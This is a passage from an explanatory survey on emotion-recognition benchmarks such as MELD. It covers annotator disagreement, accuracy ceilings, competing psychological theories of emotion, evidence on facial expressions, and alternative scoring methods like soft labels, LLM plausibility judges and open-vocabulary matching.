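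A two-to-one vote on a MELD line could have any of these causes. Asking the same annotator again some weeks later would help, because a careless mistake should be less likely than a habit to recur. Asking many more people would show whether the minority answer is common. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for systems that turn video into numerical features, proposes a check that takes less work, in which a new annotator judges clips where current models disagree with the gold label. The paper attributes low MELD scores mainly to label noise, but no clips were relabeled. "Noise" is also a poor description of habits and ambiguity, which would remain even if every annotator were careful.

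### Whether disagreement limits scores

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed with simulations that a system can agree with people more than people agree with each other, though researchers often assume it can't. They simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes by the same rule, but with a lot of randomness, so an item with a 70% probability of a "yes" got a "no" 30% of the time. A simple classifier learned from 1,000 of their labels and then labelled 100 new items.

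The annotators matched each other with an average F1 of 0.58, while the classifier matched them with 0.67. The classifier did better because it always gave the more probable answer, so it added no random errors to the comparison, whereas two annotators both add them.

Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes". The classifier's advantage grew because it settled on a threshold between theirs. The annotators did better mainly when the classifier lacked information that strongly influenced their decisions. A system that reads only MELD's transcript lacks such information, because the annotators could also hear the voices and see the faces.

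There is still a limit to how well a system can do, but it depends on how researchers form the gold label and on why the annotators disagree. With three annotators, the following invented cases all produce about 40% unanimous lines and 60% two-to-one votes, as in MELD:

| Cause of the split votes | Best possible accuracy against the majority vote |
|---|---|
| Every line has two plausible labels, and each annotator chooses the likelier one 72% of the time | 81% |
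| A fifth of the lines are completely clear, and on the rest annotators choose between two labels at random | 60% |
| Every annotator follows a fixed personal rule, and one of the three differs from the others on 60% of the lines | 100% |

In the first case, the best system always gives the likelier label, which wins a vote of three annotators 81% of the time. With five annotators it would win 86% of the time, so adding annotators raises the highest accuracy a system can reach, even though the lines are no clearer. If researchers scored the system against one randomly chosen annotator, the highest accuracy would be 72%. A fourth person with the same labeling habits would match the majority of the first three on only 64% of the lines.

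In the last case, a system could learn the annotators' rules and predict every majority vote, even though the annotators disagree just as often. Kappa therefore does not determine the highest score a system can reach. The case with random choices cannot describe MELD, because the best trained systems already match about 70% of the gold labels. Since the same three students labelled the whole dataset, some of their disagreement probably comes from consistent habits, which would allow scores above 81%.

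Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried to measure the limit for GoEmotions, which has text only and no conversations like MELD's. The study scores a system against a randomly chosen annotator. If $p_i(y)$ is the probability that an annotator gives comment $i$ the label $y$, the best system always chooses the most probable label. Its average error over $M$ comments is

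$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - \max_y p_i(y)\right)$$

GoEmotions averages only 3.4 annotators per comment, which is too few to estimate well what share of people would choose each label. Suppose 70% of people would label a comment anger and 30% sadness. Three annotators would all agree 37% of the time. The comment would then look clear, even though the best system would still be wrong for 30% of people.

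With the emotions grouped into seven categories, a standard classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. Inoshita estimated the unavoidable error at 25.8% using the votes without correction. A method that corrects for the small number of annotators gave 39.1%, which would mean that the classifier's accuracy could not be improved. Removing the estimated effect of careless answers from the uncorrected figure lowered it to 19.7%.

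Across the methods, estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, so a method that produces one has overestimated how much disagreement limits performance. Allowing for further variation in the settings, Inoshita firmly concludes only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable.

The one-third figure can't be applied to MELD, because MELD has different annotators, adds voices and faces, and uses a majority vote. Releasing the student annotators' votes would help researchers find each student's labeling habits, but three votes per line are too few to measure how ambiguous a line is. To measure that, researchers would have to show a sample of the test clips to many more people.

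## What a single emotion category leaves out

If a hundred people labelled a MELD clip, their votes would show how ambiguous it is, but each person would still have to choose one of seven words. Psychologists disagree about whether such words name distinct states, and their main theories describe parts of an emotion that no single word records.

### Ekman's six emotions

EmotionLines and MELD both use six emotions from Paul Ekman's work, plus neutral. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Ekman calls emotions "basic" in two senses. They are separate states that differ in important ways, and evolution shaped them to deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss. He lists nine characteristics of basic emotions, including a distinctive facial signal, a typical kind of trigger, a quick onset and a short duration. He describes the paper as more a research agenda than a theory, because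 it goes beyond what he and others had shown.

Ekman's strongest evidence came from faces. People in literate and preliterate cultures largely agreed on which emotion a face showed. Ekman also asked members of the remote Fore culture in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a short story. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that 34 American students then watched videos of nine of these people and chose from six emotion words, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear.

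Ekman considered the evidence for universal facial expressions strong for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, but weaker for surprise. People in one of the two preliterate cultures studied did not distinguish surprised faces from fearful ones. He expected each emotion to have a distinctive sound in the voice too, but no evidence yet covered both Western and non-Western cultures. None of this work involved labelling lines of dialogue, and it does not imply that every remark expresses one of six emotions.

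Ekman treats each emotion as a family of related states. He and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, which vary with what provoked the anger and whether the person is controlling or faking it. His theory therefore allows for much of the variation that a MELD label leaves out.

### Rival accounts

In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), the psychologist James Russell arranged 28 emotion words in a circle, with one axis running from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to arousal. Anger and fear are close together on this circle because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, so researchers often add a third axis, dominance, to separate them.

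Ekman once believed that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough to tell emotions apart, but he changed his mind because of his results on faces. But categories and scales can both be useful. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Facial expressions elicit multiplexed perceptions of emotion categories and dimensions*, found that some facial signals carry both kinds of information, while others carry only one.

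Appraisal theories explain an emotion by how someone evaluates an event. Ekman cites a goal-based version by the psychologists Stein and Trabasso, in which people are happy when they reach or keep a goal, sad when they fail to, angry when someone causes them to lose a goal, and afraid when they expect to fail. Ekman regards this as compatible with his own theory. However, an appraisal includes what the person wanted and who or what got in the way, which an emotion label leaves out.

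Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, which is much further from Ekman's, holds that the brain constructs each instance of emotion to suit the situation, using bodily sensations, past experience and learned concepts. On this view, "anger" names a varied group of episodes that need not share a facial expression or bodily pattern. Someone angry at an obstacle might scowl, smile or laugh, depending on the circumstances.

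Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, investigated how many categories people need to describe their feelings. They showed people 2,185 short videos. Some viewers described their feelings freely, some chose from 34 emotion categories, and others rated the videos on 14 scales, including valence and arousal.

The videos reliably produced 27 distinguishable kinds of reported feeling. Categories such as amusement captured the reports better than valence and arousal did, which supports Ekman's use of categories but not his short list of them. The boundaries between categories were blurred. For example, reports shaded gradually from anxiety into fear, horror and disgust. Ekman, by contrast, does not think the boundaries between his emotion families are fuzzy.

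The 27 categories describe how viewers felt about videos, so they can't be applied directly to what speakers express in conversation. But they suggest that MELD's seven labels combine states that people can tell apart.

### Inferring emotion from a face

The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues tested the common belief that faces reveal these six emotions. The largest analysis they cite combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% across the six. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, a reposted magazine article, says that people in urban cultures scowl only about 35% of the time when angry, even counting partial scowls.

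These figures show how often an angry person scowls, but an emotion detector needs to know how often a scowling person is angry. Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference. It depends on how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose that people are angry 10% of the time, scowl in 35% of those moments, and scowl in 5% of all other moments. Then

$$P(\text{anger} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.35 \times 0.10}{0.35 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.44$$

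A detector that labeled every scowl as anger would be wrong more than half the time. If people scowled in 15% of the moments when they were not angry, perhaps because they were concentrating or confused, only about 21% of scowls would express anger. The actual rate of scowling without anger is largely unknown because most studies do not report how often an expression occurs without the expected emotion.

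Facial expressions depend heavily on the situation. In two studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled with raised cheeks, an expression many researchers associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

How people interpret faces also varies by culture. When Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw Ekman's photographs of the Fore, they matched his labels no more often than chance. They and the Maori of New Zealand reliably interpreted the supposed face of fear, with wide eyes and a gasp, as anger or a threat. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional episodes in a small, remote society, so it was unknown how much the expressions themselves vary in such societies.

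The review also found that people seem to agree more when they choose from a short list of answers. Someone shown a scowl and six emotion words cannot answer "confused" or "in pain". When researchers provided stories about other states, participants described scowling faces as determined or puzzled and wide-eyed faces as hopeful. MELD's annotators also chose from a short list, and their moderate agreement might have been lower if they had described each line in their own words.

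Barrett and colleagues conclude that no one can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl without knowing the context. They recommend combining facial movements with many other measurements, such as measurements of the voice, the body and the situation.

MELD's annotators had the words, the voice and the rest of the scene, so the review is a stronger objection to software that uses only faces than to MELD. But according to the review, no known measurement of the body or brain can reliably identify which emotion someone has. In anger, for example, sweating can rise, fall or stay the same. The labels in any dataset therefore depend on somebody's judgment, and a system's "accuracy" is its agreement with that judgment.

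### Replies and newer work

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) estimated an average effect size of 0.13 for the co-occurrence of an emotion and its full predicted expression, and 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. Defenders of basic emotions dispute how to interpret these numbers.

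Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also argue that it would be larger if the analysis had included studies that compared the same person at different times and counted studies of amusement in the main results for happiness.

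Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is strong evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected. But at that correlation, differences in reported feeling account for only about 9% of the variation in expression, which is far too little to identify one person's emotion from one face.

Ekman's idea of emotion families partly answers the criticism, because it doesn't require an angry person to make the standard angry face. But he also proposes that some elements appear in every anger expression, including lowered brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips. The low figures for partial expressions count against that claim, unless people in the studies often suppressed their expressions or felt little emotion.

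Newer work has moved towards separating feeling from expression. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) introduces a journal issue that includes a review of 49 neuroscience articles. The review concludes that experience and expression are at least partly separable, and that control processes in the front of the brain affect what appears on the face. Expressing and recognizing emotion are also partly separate. Damage to one area on the right side of the brain can impair people's ability to express emotion in their voice but not their ability to understand it in others, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse.

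Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals cite limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identify in their 2019 review. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not cover a system that reads only written text.

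### One line with three labels

Annotators split their votes on the line "You know? Forget it!" among sadness, disgust and anger. Poria and colleagues dropped lines without a majority, so this one should not be in MELD. Yet their example of MELD's format contains the same words, spoken by Rachel to Joey in season 9 and labelled sadness. The line may occur twice in the show, or the annotators may have settled on a label later.

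In the season 9 scene, Joey asks, "But then who? The waitress I went out with last month?" and Rachel gives up, saying "Forget it!" If the annotators split on this line, appraisal theory and Ekman's account help to explain the three labels. By Stein and Trabasso's definitions, Rachel is sad because she has failed to make Joey understand, and angry because he is the reason. Ekman describes disgust as a response that makes a person turn away from something literally or metaphorically offensive, and "Forget it!" is a way of turning away. The annotators may have understood the scene in the same way but chosen labels for different parts of it.

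A single label therefore loses any mixture of emotions. It also hides what the annotators agreed on, since all three chose an unpleasant emotion. On Russell's scales, they might have given similar valence ratings and differed mainly on arousal, because anger usually involves higher arousal than sadness.

The label also does not show how strong the emotion is. "Sadness" could mean that Rachel is briefly disappointed or miserable. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) describes how annotators of the Hemingway passages also rated each emotion from 0 to 10 and could add their own words. For one sentence, one annotator chose anticipation and fear, while another wrote "pessimism". An exact comparison of labels would count this as disagreement, even though pessimism is close to a combination of anticipation and fear.

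A single label also leaves out the cause and target of the emotion. Rachel could be angry with Joey for being slow or with herself for starting the conversation. An assistant given only the label "anger" would have no basis for choosing between explaining something, apologizing and leaving her alone.

The label also doesn't record whether the feeling is sincere. A viewer who knows that Rachel is attracted to Joey by this point in the series may think she is hiding embarrassment behind irritation. Even young children hide their feelings. In experiments that Barrett and colleagues describe, preschoolers who received a disappointing present smiled and thanked the adult, although their slumped shoulders and lowered eyes suggested they were not pleased.

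Irony causes a similar problem. MELD's annotators split between surprise, anger and joy on "I was surprised to see a kangaroo in a World War epic." The speaker might be sincerely surprised, complaining about the film or enjoying a joke about it. If the line is ironic, a system that answers "surprise" may have matched the word "surprised" without detecting the irony.

Finally, one label covers the whole utterance, even if the emotion changes. Rachel seems to start an explanation with "You know?" and abandon it with "Forget it!" According to MELD's time stamps, her line lasts 2.2 seconds and begins 1.5 seconds after Joey's ends. If the stamps are right, neither clip includes that pause, when her first reaction to his question may have shown on her face.

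### What "neutral" covers

Ekman's theory explains why a dataset needs a neutral label, even though neutral is not one of his emotions. If emotions are brief responses to important events, people will have none during much of an ordinary conversation. By contrast, a speaker always has some position on Russell's scales. A contented remark and a bored one are both low in arousal, but the first is pleasant and the second unpleasant. An annotator might label both neutral, and MELD would then give both a neutral sentiment too.

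An annotator may choose "neutral" because the speaker shows no emotion, because the emotion is too weak to justify another label, or because it is not on the list, as with curiosity, embarrassment or relief. The speaker may also be hiding the emotion well, or the annotator may be unsure. One annotator labeled "Oh no-no, give me some specifics" as anger, another as sadness and the third as neutral. The third label does not show whether that annotator noticed any emotion.

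People's threshold for seeing an emotion also depends on what they have been looking at. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants sorted faces ranging from neutral to scowling into "calm" and "upset". Those who saw more scowling faces came to require a stronger scowl before choosing "upset", while those who saw more calm faces came to require a weaker one. MELD's annotators watched thousands of clips from a sitcom, where characters often react strongly, so they may have come to label mild irritation as neutral more often than they would have at the start. If so, a system trained on MELD could learn to overlook irritation that matters in ordinary conversation.

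### Acted comedy

Emotion labels for sitcom characters cannot be checked against the characters' feelings, because the characters have none. The actors' feelings are no substitute. The actor playing Rachel can deliver a sad line without feeling sad, so an interview or a heart-rate monitor would provide information about her but not about Rachel. The closest alternative would be to ask the writer and actor what they intended, which MELD does not record.

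Actors also vary their facial expressions when portraying the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors posing for a range of scenarios. The faces for some emotions were moderately consistent and distinctive, but less distinctive in the most intense scenarios. This suggests that learning six standard expressions is not enough for a system to recognise emotions in acted faces.

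Acted emotion may be easier to recognize than real emotion. When researchers asked students in several countries to pose an emotion, their faces matched the expected expressions more closely than spontaneous expressions usually do. A script also usually supplies the reason for a feeling, and comedy can exaggerate anger or fear to get a laugh. A system trained on such performances may fail to recognize these emotions when people show them less openly.

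### What categories do well

Categories are still useful because annotators can assign them quickly. Rating the intensity, cause, target and sincerity of MELD's 13,708 utterances would have taken several times as long, and the annotators would probably have disagreed about some of those ratings too.

Categories also make results easy to compare. It's easy to check whether two systems chose the same label, but comparing two written descriptions of Rachel's feelings requires a judgment about whether they mean the same thing. For a simple purpose, such as finding the angriest calls to a help line, a rough label may be enough.

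They also match how people talk. A friend who had watched the scene would be more likely to call Rachel "upset" or "annoyed" than to place her on scales of valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner's results support this preference. Ekman quotes an analysis of how people sort emotion words, which suggests that a hundred or more of them may refer to a handful of basic emotions. The more specific words add how strong the emotion is, as "furious" and "annoyed" do for anger, or what caused it. A label from a short list can therefore reasonably summarize what someone feels if the user does not need those details.

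## Scoring against more than one acceptable emotion

If a line is both sad and angry, a fairer test would accept either answer. Researchers have tried four ways to allow this: accepting any label an annotator chose, asking a language model which labels are plausible, comparing the system's probabilities with the spread of the annotators' votes, and dropping the fixed list of labels to compare sets of words instead.

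### Accepting any annotator's label

The simplest rule counts an answer as correct if at least one annotator gave it. MELD's three annotators chose anger, surprise and neutral for "Or, call an ambulance." Under this rule, a system would be wrong only if it answered joy, sadness, fear or disgust.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues applied this rule to the 200 MELD lines they had relabelled, each of which had its original label and four new ones. Eight language models, tested zero-shot, scored between 0.79 and 0.93. Many answers that count as errors under the usual scoring are therefore ones that some person would give.

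But the rule is very lenient. A random guess among seven labels succeeds 14% of the time if the annotators all agree, 29% if they gave two different labels, and 43% if they gave three. The paper's results table has no score for random guessing or for always answering "neutral".

By a rough estimate, a system that answered neutral on every line could score close to the weakest model's 0.79. If 47% of the votes were for neutral, as in MELD as a whole, and kappa for neutral against everything else was 0.43, a standard model of correlated votes (the beta-binomial) predicts at least one neutral vote among five on about 76% of lines. The sample had to include every emotion, so its neutral share may have been lower. At a 30% share, the prediction falls to 57%.

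The models favoured safe answers. When they agreed on a MELD line, their answer was neutral or positive 83% of the time, and they still mostly missed fear and disgust.

The rule may also hide differences between models. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on MELD is six points below LLaMA-70B's, but here it scores 0.89 and LLaMA-70B scores 0.84. With 200 lines, each score has a margin of error of four or five points, so the reversal could be due to chance.

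Adding annotators makes the test easier still, because one careless vote can make a label acceptable. A tester could require two votes, or give partial credit, so that a label chosen by two of five annotators earns 0.4. The tester could also score each annotator against the other four to see how well a person does under the same rule.

### Asking a language model what is plausible

Ben Khalifa and colleagues also tried a method that needs no extra votes for each line. They gave a language model the line, the dialogue around it and one emotion, and had it judge whether that emotion was plausible. They repeated this for all seven labels and counted a system's answer as correct if the model had judged it plausible.

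MELD's annotators labelled "You know? Forget it!" as sadness, disgust and anger. Suppose a judge accepts sadness, anger and surprise and rejects the other four labels. It misses disgust and wrongly accepts surprise, so it matches the annotators on five of seven decisions, or 71%. Each side accepted three labels and rejected four, so chance agreement is (3/7)² + (4/7)² = 0.51, and kappa is (0.71 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.42.

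Real judges did about that well or somewhat better. On MELD, kappa between six judges and the human annotators ranged from 0.40 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.56 for Qwen3.5-35B, and accuracy ranged from 72% to 82%. Ben Khalifa and colleagues call the agreement strong, which seems overstated.

They also argue that the judges rarely accept implausible emotions, citing low false positive rates. But in every row of their table, the false positive rate is exactly 100% minus the accuracy, so the column probably shows the overall error rate. It is therefore unclear how often the judges wrongly accept a label. This matters a lot for scoring because if a line has two plausible labels and the judge wrongly accepts 20% of the other five, it will accept one bad answer per line on average.

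A more serious risk is that the judge shares the tested model's biases. If a model labels mild irritation as neutral, the same model acting as judge will probably rate "neutral" as plausible. LLaMA-70B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model are both tested models and judges in the paper. Using a judge from another developer may not solve the problem, since the eight tested models gave the same answer on 69% of the MELD lines.

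The average kappa could easily hide a bias that the judge shares with the tested models, because many of the judge's decisions are easy, such as rejecting fear for a cheerful greeting. Scores depend only on its decisions about the labels that models choose, and a shared bias would make the judge least reliable on those. A better check would compare the judge with people only on the tested models' answers, especially those that differ from the gold label.

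The judge also works from text, whereas MELD's annotators had the video clip. It might reject the gold label, disgust, for "Great, now he is waving back" because the text doesn't convey the speaker's flat tone.

### Comparing distributions

A soft label keeps the whole distribution of votes. If two annotators choose anger and one chooses sadness, the soft label $p$ is 0.67 for anger, 0.33 for sadness and zero for the other five emotions. The system gives a probability $q_c$ for each emotion $c$, and the score measures how far apart the two distributions are.

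Cross-entropy penalizes a system for giving low probability to labels that people chose:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 q_c$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both distributions with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}$$

JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. For both measures, lower is better. Here are three invented systems on the two-to-one line:

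| | Anger | Sadness | Neutral | Top answer | Cross-entropy | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | Anger | 0.92 | 0 |
| System A | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Right | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| System B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Right | 2.23 | 0.17 |
| System C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | Wrong | 1.13 | 0.05 |

Under ordinary accuracy, A and B are equally good and C is wrong. Both distribution measures rank C well above B, because B gave almost no probability to an emotion that one annotator in three chose. The annotators' own score of 0.92 is the lowest possible cross-entropy for this line. Subtracting it from a system's cross-entropy gives another common measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

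*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two speech models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 collections of emotional speech. It could compare distributions only on the five collections with individual votes, which include IEMOCAP but not MELD. It gave each model five differently worded prompts and treated the five answers as votes. This produced a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) than a single direct prompt in 11 of 12 comparisons.

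Zhang and colleagues compare untrained speech models with trained classifiers only on single-label F1, where the trained classifiers generally score higher. Their results therefore don't establish their conclusion that the untrained models capture the ambiguity of emotion in a way that trained classifiers do not.

One of their results also shows a weakness in the measures. When a prompt asked Qwen2-Audio to describe the voice before answering, an average of 93% of its answers were unreadable, and the scoring program replaced each of these with equal probabilities for every emotion. The resulting predictions had the lowest KL divergence of any setting on all six test sets. On both MSP-Podcast test sets, they even had a lower JSD than the model's real answers to the direct prompt. A system can thus score well by assigning every emotion the same probability, so a report of soft-label results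 should include the score for equal probabilities.

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared four small language models with a RoBERTa classifier trained on GoEmotions. They asked each language model for the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, 40 times per comment. The classifier came much closer to the human distribution, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.30. The language models' JSD ranged from 0.45 for Qwen3-8B to 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the comments may have been in RoBERTa's training data, since the description of the sample does not rule this out.

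They also checked whether the models were uncertain about the same comments as people. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.92 for a two-to-one split. Human and model entropy correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 for the language models, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge that repeated answers from one model are a questionable substitute for different people's opinions.

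The first half of their title, that language models capture the labels, is only partly true. The four models did well on emotions with telltale words, such as gratitude, where each model's correlation with human votes was above 0.6. For approval, the correlation was 0.15 or less. Even on comments where every annotator agreed, the models' JSD was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Some of that gap may come from the prompt, which let the models list several emotions per comment.

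Qwen3-8B led because it overused "neutral" by 16 percentage points and made cautious predictions for the other emotions, which avoided large errors. It didn't track human uncertainty any better than the other models did. Adjusting the models' outputs with some human-labelled comments lowered JSD by up to 14%, but the models still did far worse than RoBERTa.

All these measures treat the annotators' votes as the true distribution, but three votes are a very poor estimate of it. With three votes, each emotion's share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. If two of three annotators choose anger, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all people who would choose it runs from about 9% to 99%.

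Suppose 60% of people would label a line anger and 40% would label it sadness. A system that gave exactly those percentages would still have an average JSD of about 0.09 against the votes of three annotators, three times that of System A above. The sampling error from using so few annotators averages out enough over thousands of lines to compare two systems, but it makes the score for any one line nearly meaningless. With 100 annotators, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 10 points.

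### Letting the system use any emotion word

The first three methods keep MELD's list of seven labels. *OV-MER* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed open-vocabulary recognition, in which a system can give any number of emotion words. In one clip, a smiling woman jokes that even people who can't read enjoy films. The original label is happy, and the open-vocabulary labels are humor, mockery and irony. The dataset has 236 different emotion words, and most clips have two to four.

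*Explainable Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, estimated how much a single label leaves out. It used 332 clips from Chinese films and television, each originally given one of six labels. The original label was among the open-vocabulary labels 92% of the time, so it was rarely wrong, but it covered only 51% of them. GPT-3.5 extracted the open-vocabulary labels from written descriptions before people checked them, so the 51% partly depends on how many emotions GPT-3.5 tended to find.

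To score a system, the tester first groups words with similar meanings, so that "joyful" matches "happy". Let $Y_i$ be the reference words for clip $i$, $\hat{Y}_i$ the system's words, and $M$ the function that replaces each word with its group. Lian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MER 2025*, the report on an annual emotion-recognition challenge, define precision and recall over $N$ clips as

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|M(Y_i) \cap M(\hat{Y}_i)|}{|M(\hat{Y}_i)|} \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|M(Y_i) \cap M(\hat{Y}_i)|}{|M(Y_i)|}$$

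and combine them into F1 in the usual way.

The result depends heavily on the grouping. Suppose a system answers "amused", "sarcastic" and "happy" for the woman's joke, and that a coarse grouping puts humor and happiness under joy, and mockery and irony under anger:

| Grouping | Reference | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | humor, mockery, irony | amused, sarcastic, happy | 0 |
| Synonyms | humor, mockery, irony | humor, irony, happy | 0.67 |
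| Coarse | joy, anger | joy, anger | 1 |

The challenge uses emotion wheels, diagrams with a few basic emotions in the centre and more specific ones further out. The coarse score replaces each emotion word with the corresponding emotion in the innermost ring, and the fine score uses the second ring. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) explains that researchers don't agree on one wheel, so the results are averaged over five.

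AffectGPT, a model specialized in emotion, was the best baseline in the 2025 challenge. On 1,200 clips, the same answers from AffectGPT scored 57.4 with the coarse grouping and 36.4 with the fine one. The best general-purpose model without emotion training, mPLUG-Owl, scored 46.3 and 27.3. The official score was the average of the two, which gave AffectGPT 46.9.

The official score for the next edition uses only the coarse grouping. *MER 2026* (Lian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.3 for AffectGPT on 1,000 new clips. This is 13 points above the previous official score, but about 10 of those points come from dropping the fine score. The change also undoes much of the purpose of an open vocabulary, because a system gains nothing by choosing the more accurate word if "furious" and "annoyed" both become "anger".

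With the fine grouping, if a system answers with a basic word such as "angry", the method in *OV-MER* has to pick one of several more specific words in the wheel's second ring to represent it, and that choice can decide whether the answer matches. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), which also averages over five wheels, counts only exact matches between groups.

The earlier alternative used GPT-3.5 to group the words. *OV-MER* warns that this is costly and that results become hard to reproduce once OpenAI withdraws the model version. The 2023 paper found that GPT-3.5 sometimes grouped mixed Chinese and English words by language instead of meaning. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) still uses GPT-3.5-Turbo for grouping, so its scores are not comparable with those from emotion wheels.

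The coarse score also rewards long lists. Suppose a wheel has six basic emotions and the reference words for each clip cover two of them. A system that lists all six every time gets 100% recall and 33% precision, for an F1 of 50. That is higher than mPLUG-Owl's coarse score and every untrained model's score in the 2026 report. The real figure depends on the wheels and clips, and neither challenge report includes such a baseline. The 2023 paper tested guessing one of six basic labels at random, which scored about 19 on an earlier version of the measure.

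Some of the reference words also come from AI systems. For the 2025 challenge, the organizers pooled the answers of the previous year's six best teams. Four annotators then selected the words they considered correct and could add others. In a second round, each word needed the support of at least two annotators. This produces richer lists than asking people to start from nothing. But annotators are more likely to approve a word they are shown than to think of it themselves, which favours systems similar to those that supplied the suggestions.

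Another track of the 2025 challenge instead removes ambiguity from the test. At least five people labelled each of 10,000 clips, and the organizers kept only those where 80% or more agreed on one of six basic labels. That left 2,026 clips, on which the best baseline reached a weighted F1 of 78.6. Results on this test give little evidence of how a system would perform on the other four-fifths of the clips.

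The 2026 challenge also has a track that doesn't rely on matching words. A system sees a video and two written descriptions of the person's emotion, and has to choose the one that people preferred. Qwen2.5-Omni did so 79% of the time without training for the task, while four of the six models tested scored between 49% and 55%, close to guessing. The organizers again kept only clear cases, 379 of 1,000 pairs.

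### Which methods MELD can support

MELD's public files have one label per line and no individual votes, which rules out most of these methods:

| Method | Data it needs | Possible with MELD as released? |
|---|---|---|
| Any annotator's label | Individual votes | No |
| Plausibility judge | The dialogue, plus human votes on a sample to check the judge | Yes, but without a way to check the judge |
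| Distribution comparison | Many votes per line, and probabilities from the system | No |
| Open vocabulary | Several free-choice words per clip, and a grouping of words | No |

A tester could run the open-vocabulary measure with MELD's gold label as the only reference word. But a system that answered "angry" and "frustrated" for "This guy fell asleep!" could lose precision for "frustrated", even though MELD's creators describe Chandler's face as both.

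For systems that use only text, the five votes per line in EmotionLines are a partial substitute.

If Poria and colleagues released the three students' votes, researchers could apply the any-annotator rule to the whole test set and check a judge against it.

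## Tests that ask for more than the name of an emotion

MELD labels Rachel's line "You know? Forget it!" as sadness. A friend watching the scene would also know that she is giving up because Joey keeps missing the point, expect her to get irritated if he presses her, and see that he should probably drop the subject. Affective understanding in this wider sense includes naming an emotion, explaining its cause, predicting what the person will feel or do, and responding well.

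*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list for AI systems: sensing emotional cues, explaining emotions, responding to them, and adapting to the person over time. Many of the benchmarks it reviews mainly test sensing.

### Finding the cause in *Friends*

The most direct extensions of MELD are tests that ask for the cause of an emotion, because researchers built them on the same clips. *Multimodal Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction in Conversations* (2021) introduced the dataset Emotion-Cause-in-Friends. For each line with an emotion other than neutral, annotators marked the line or lines containing the event or remark that caused it. In one scene, Monica and Chandler have just ended a quarrel. The cause of one joyful line is the line before it, "You made up!" Soon afterwards, Phoebe is disgusted because the couple are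 kissing in front of her, so the cause is in the clip of her own line.

This became a public competition in 2024, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe in *SemEval-2024 Task 3*. They released the existing dataset for training and labelled 341 more *Friends* conversations as a test set. They also corrected transcripts and time stamps that did not match the video, a known problem with MELD.

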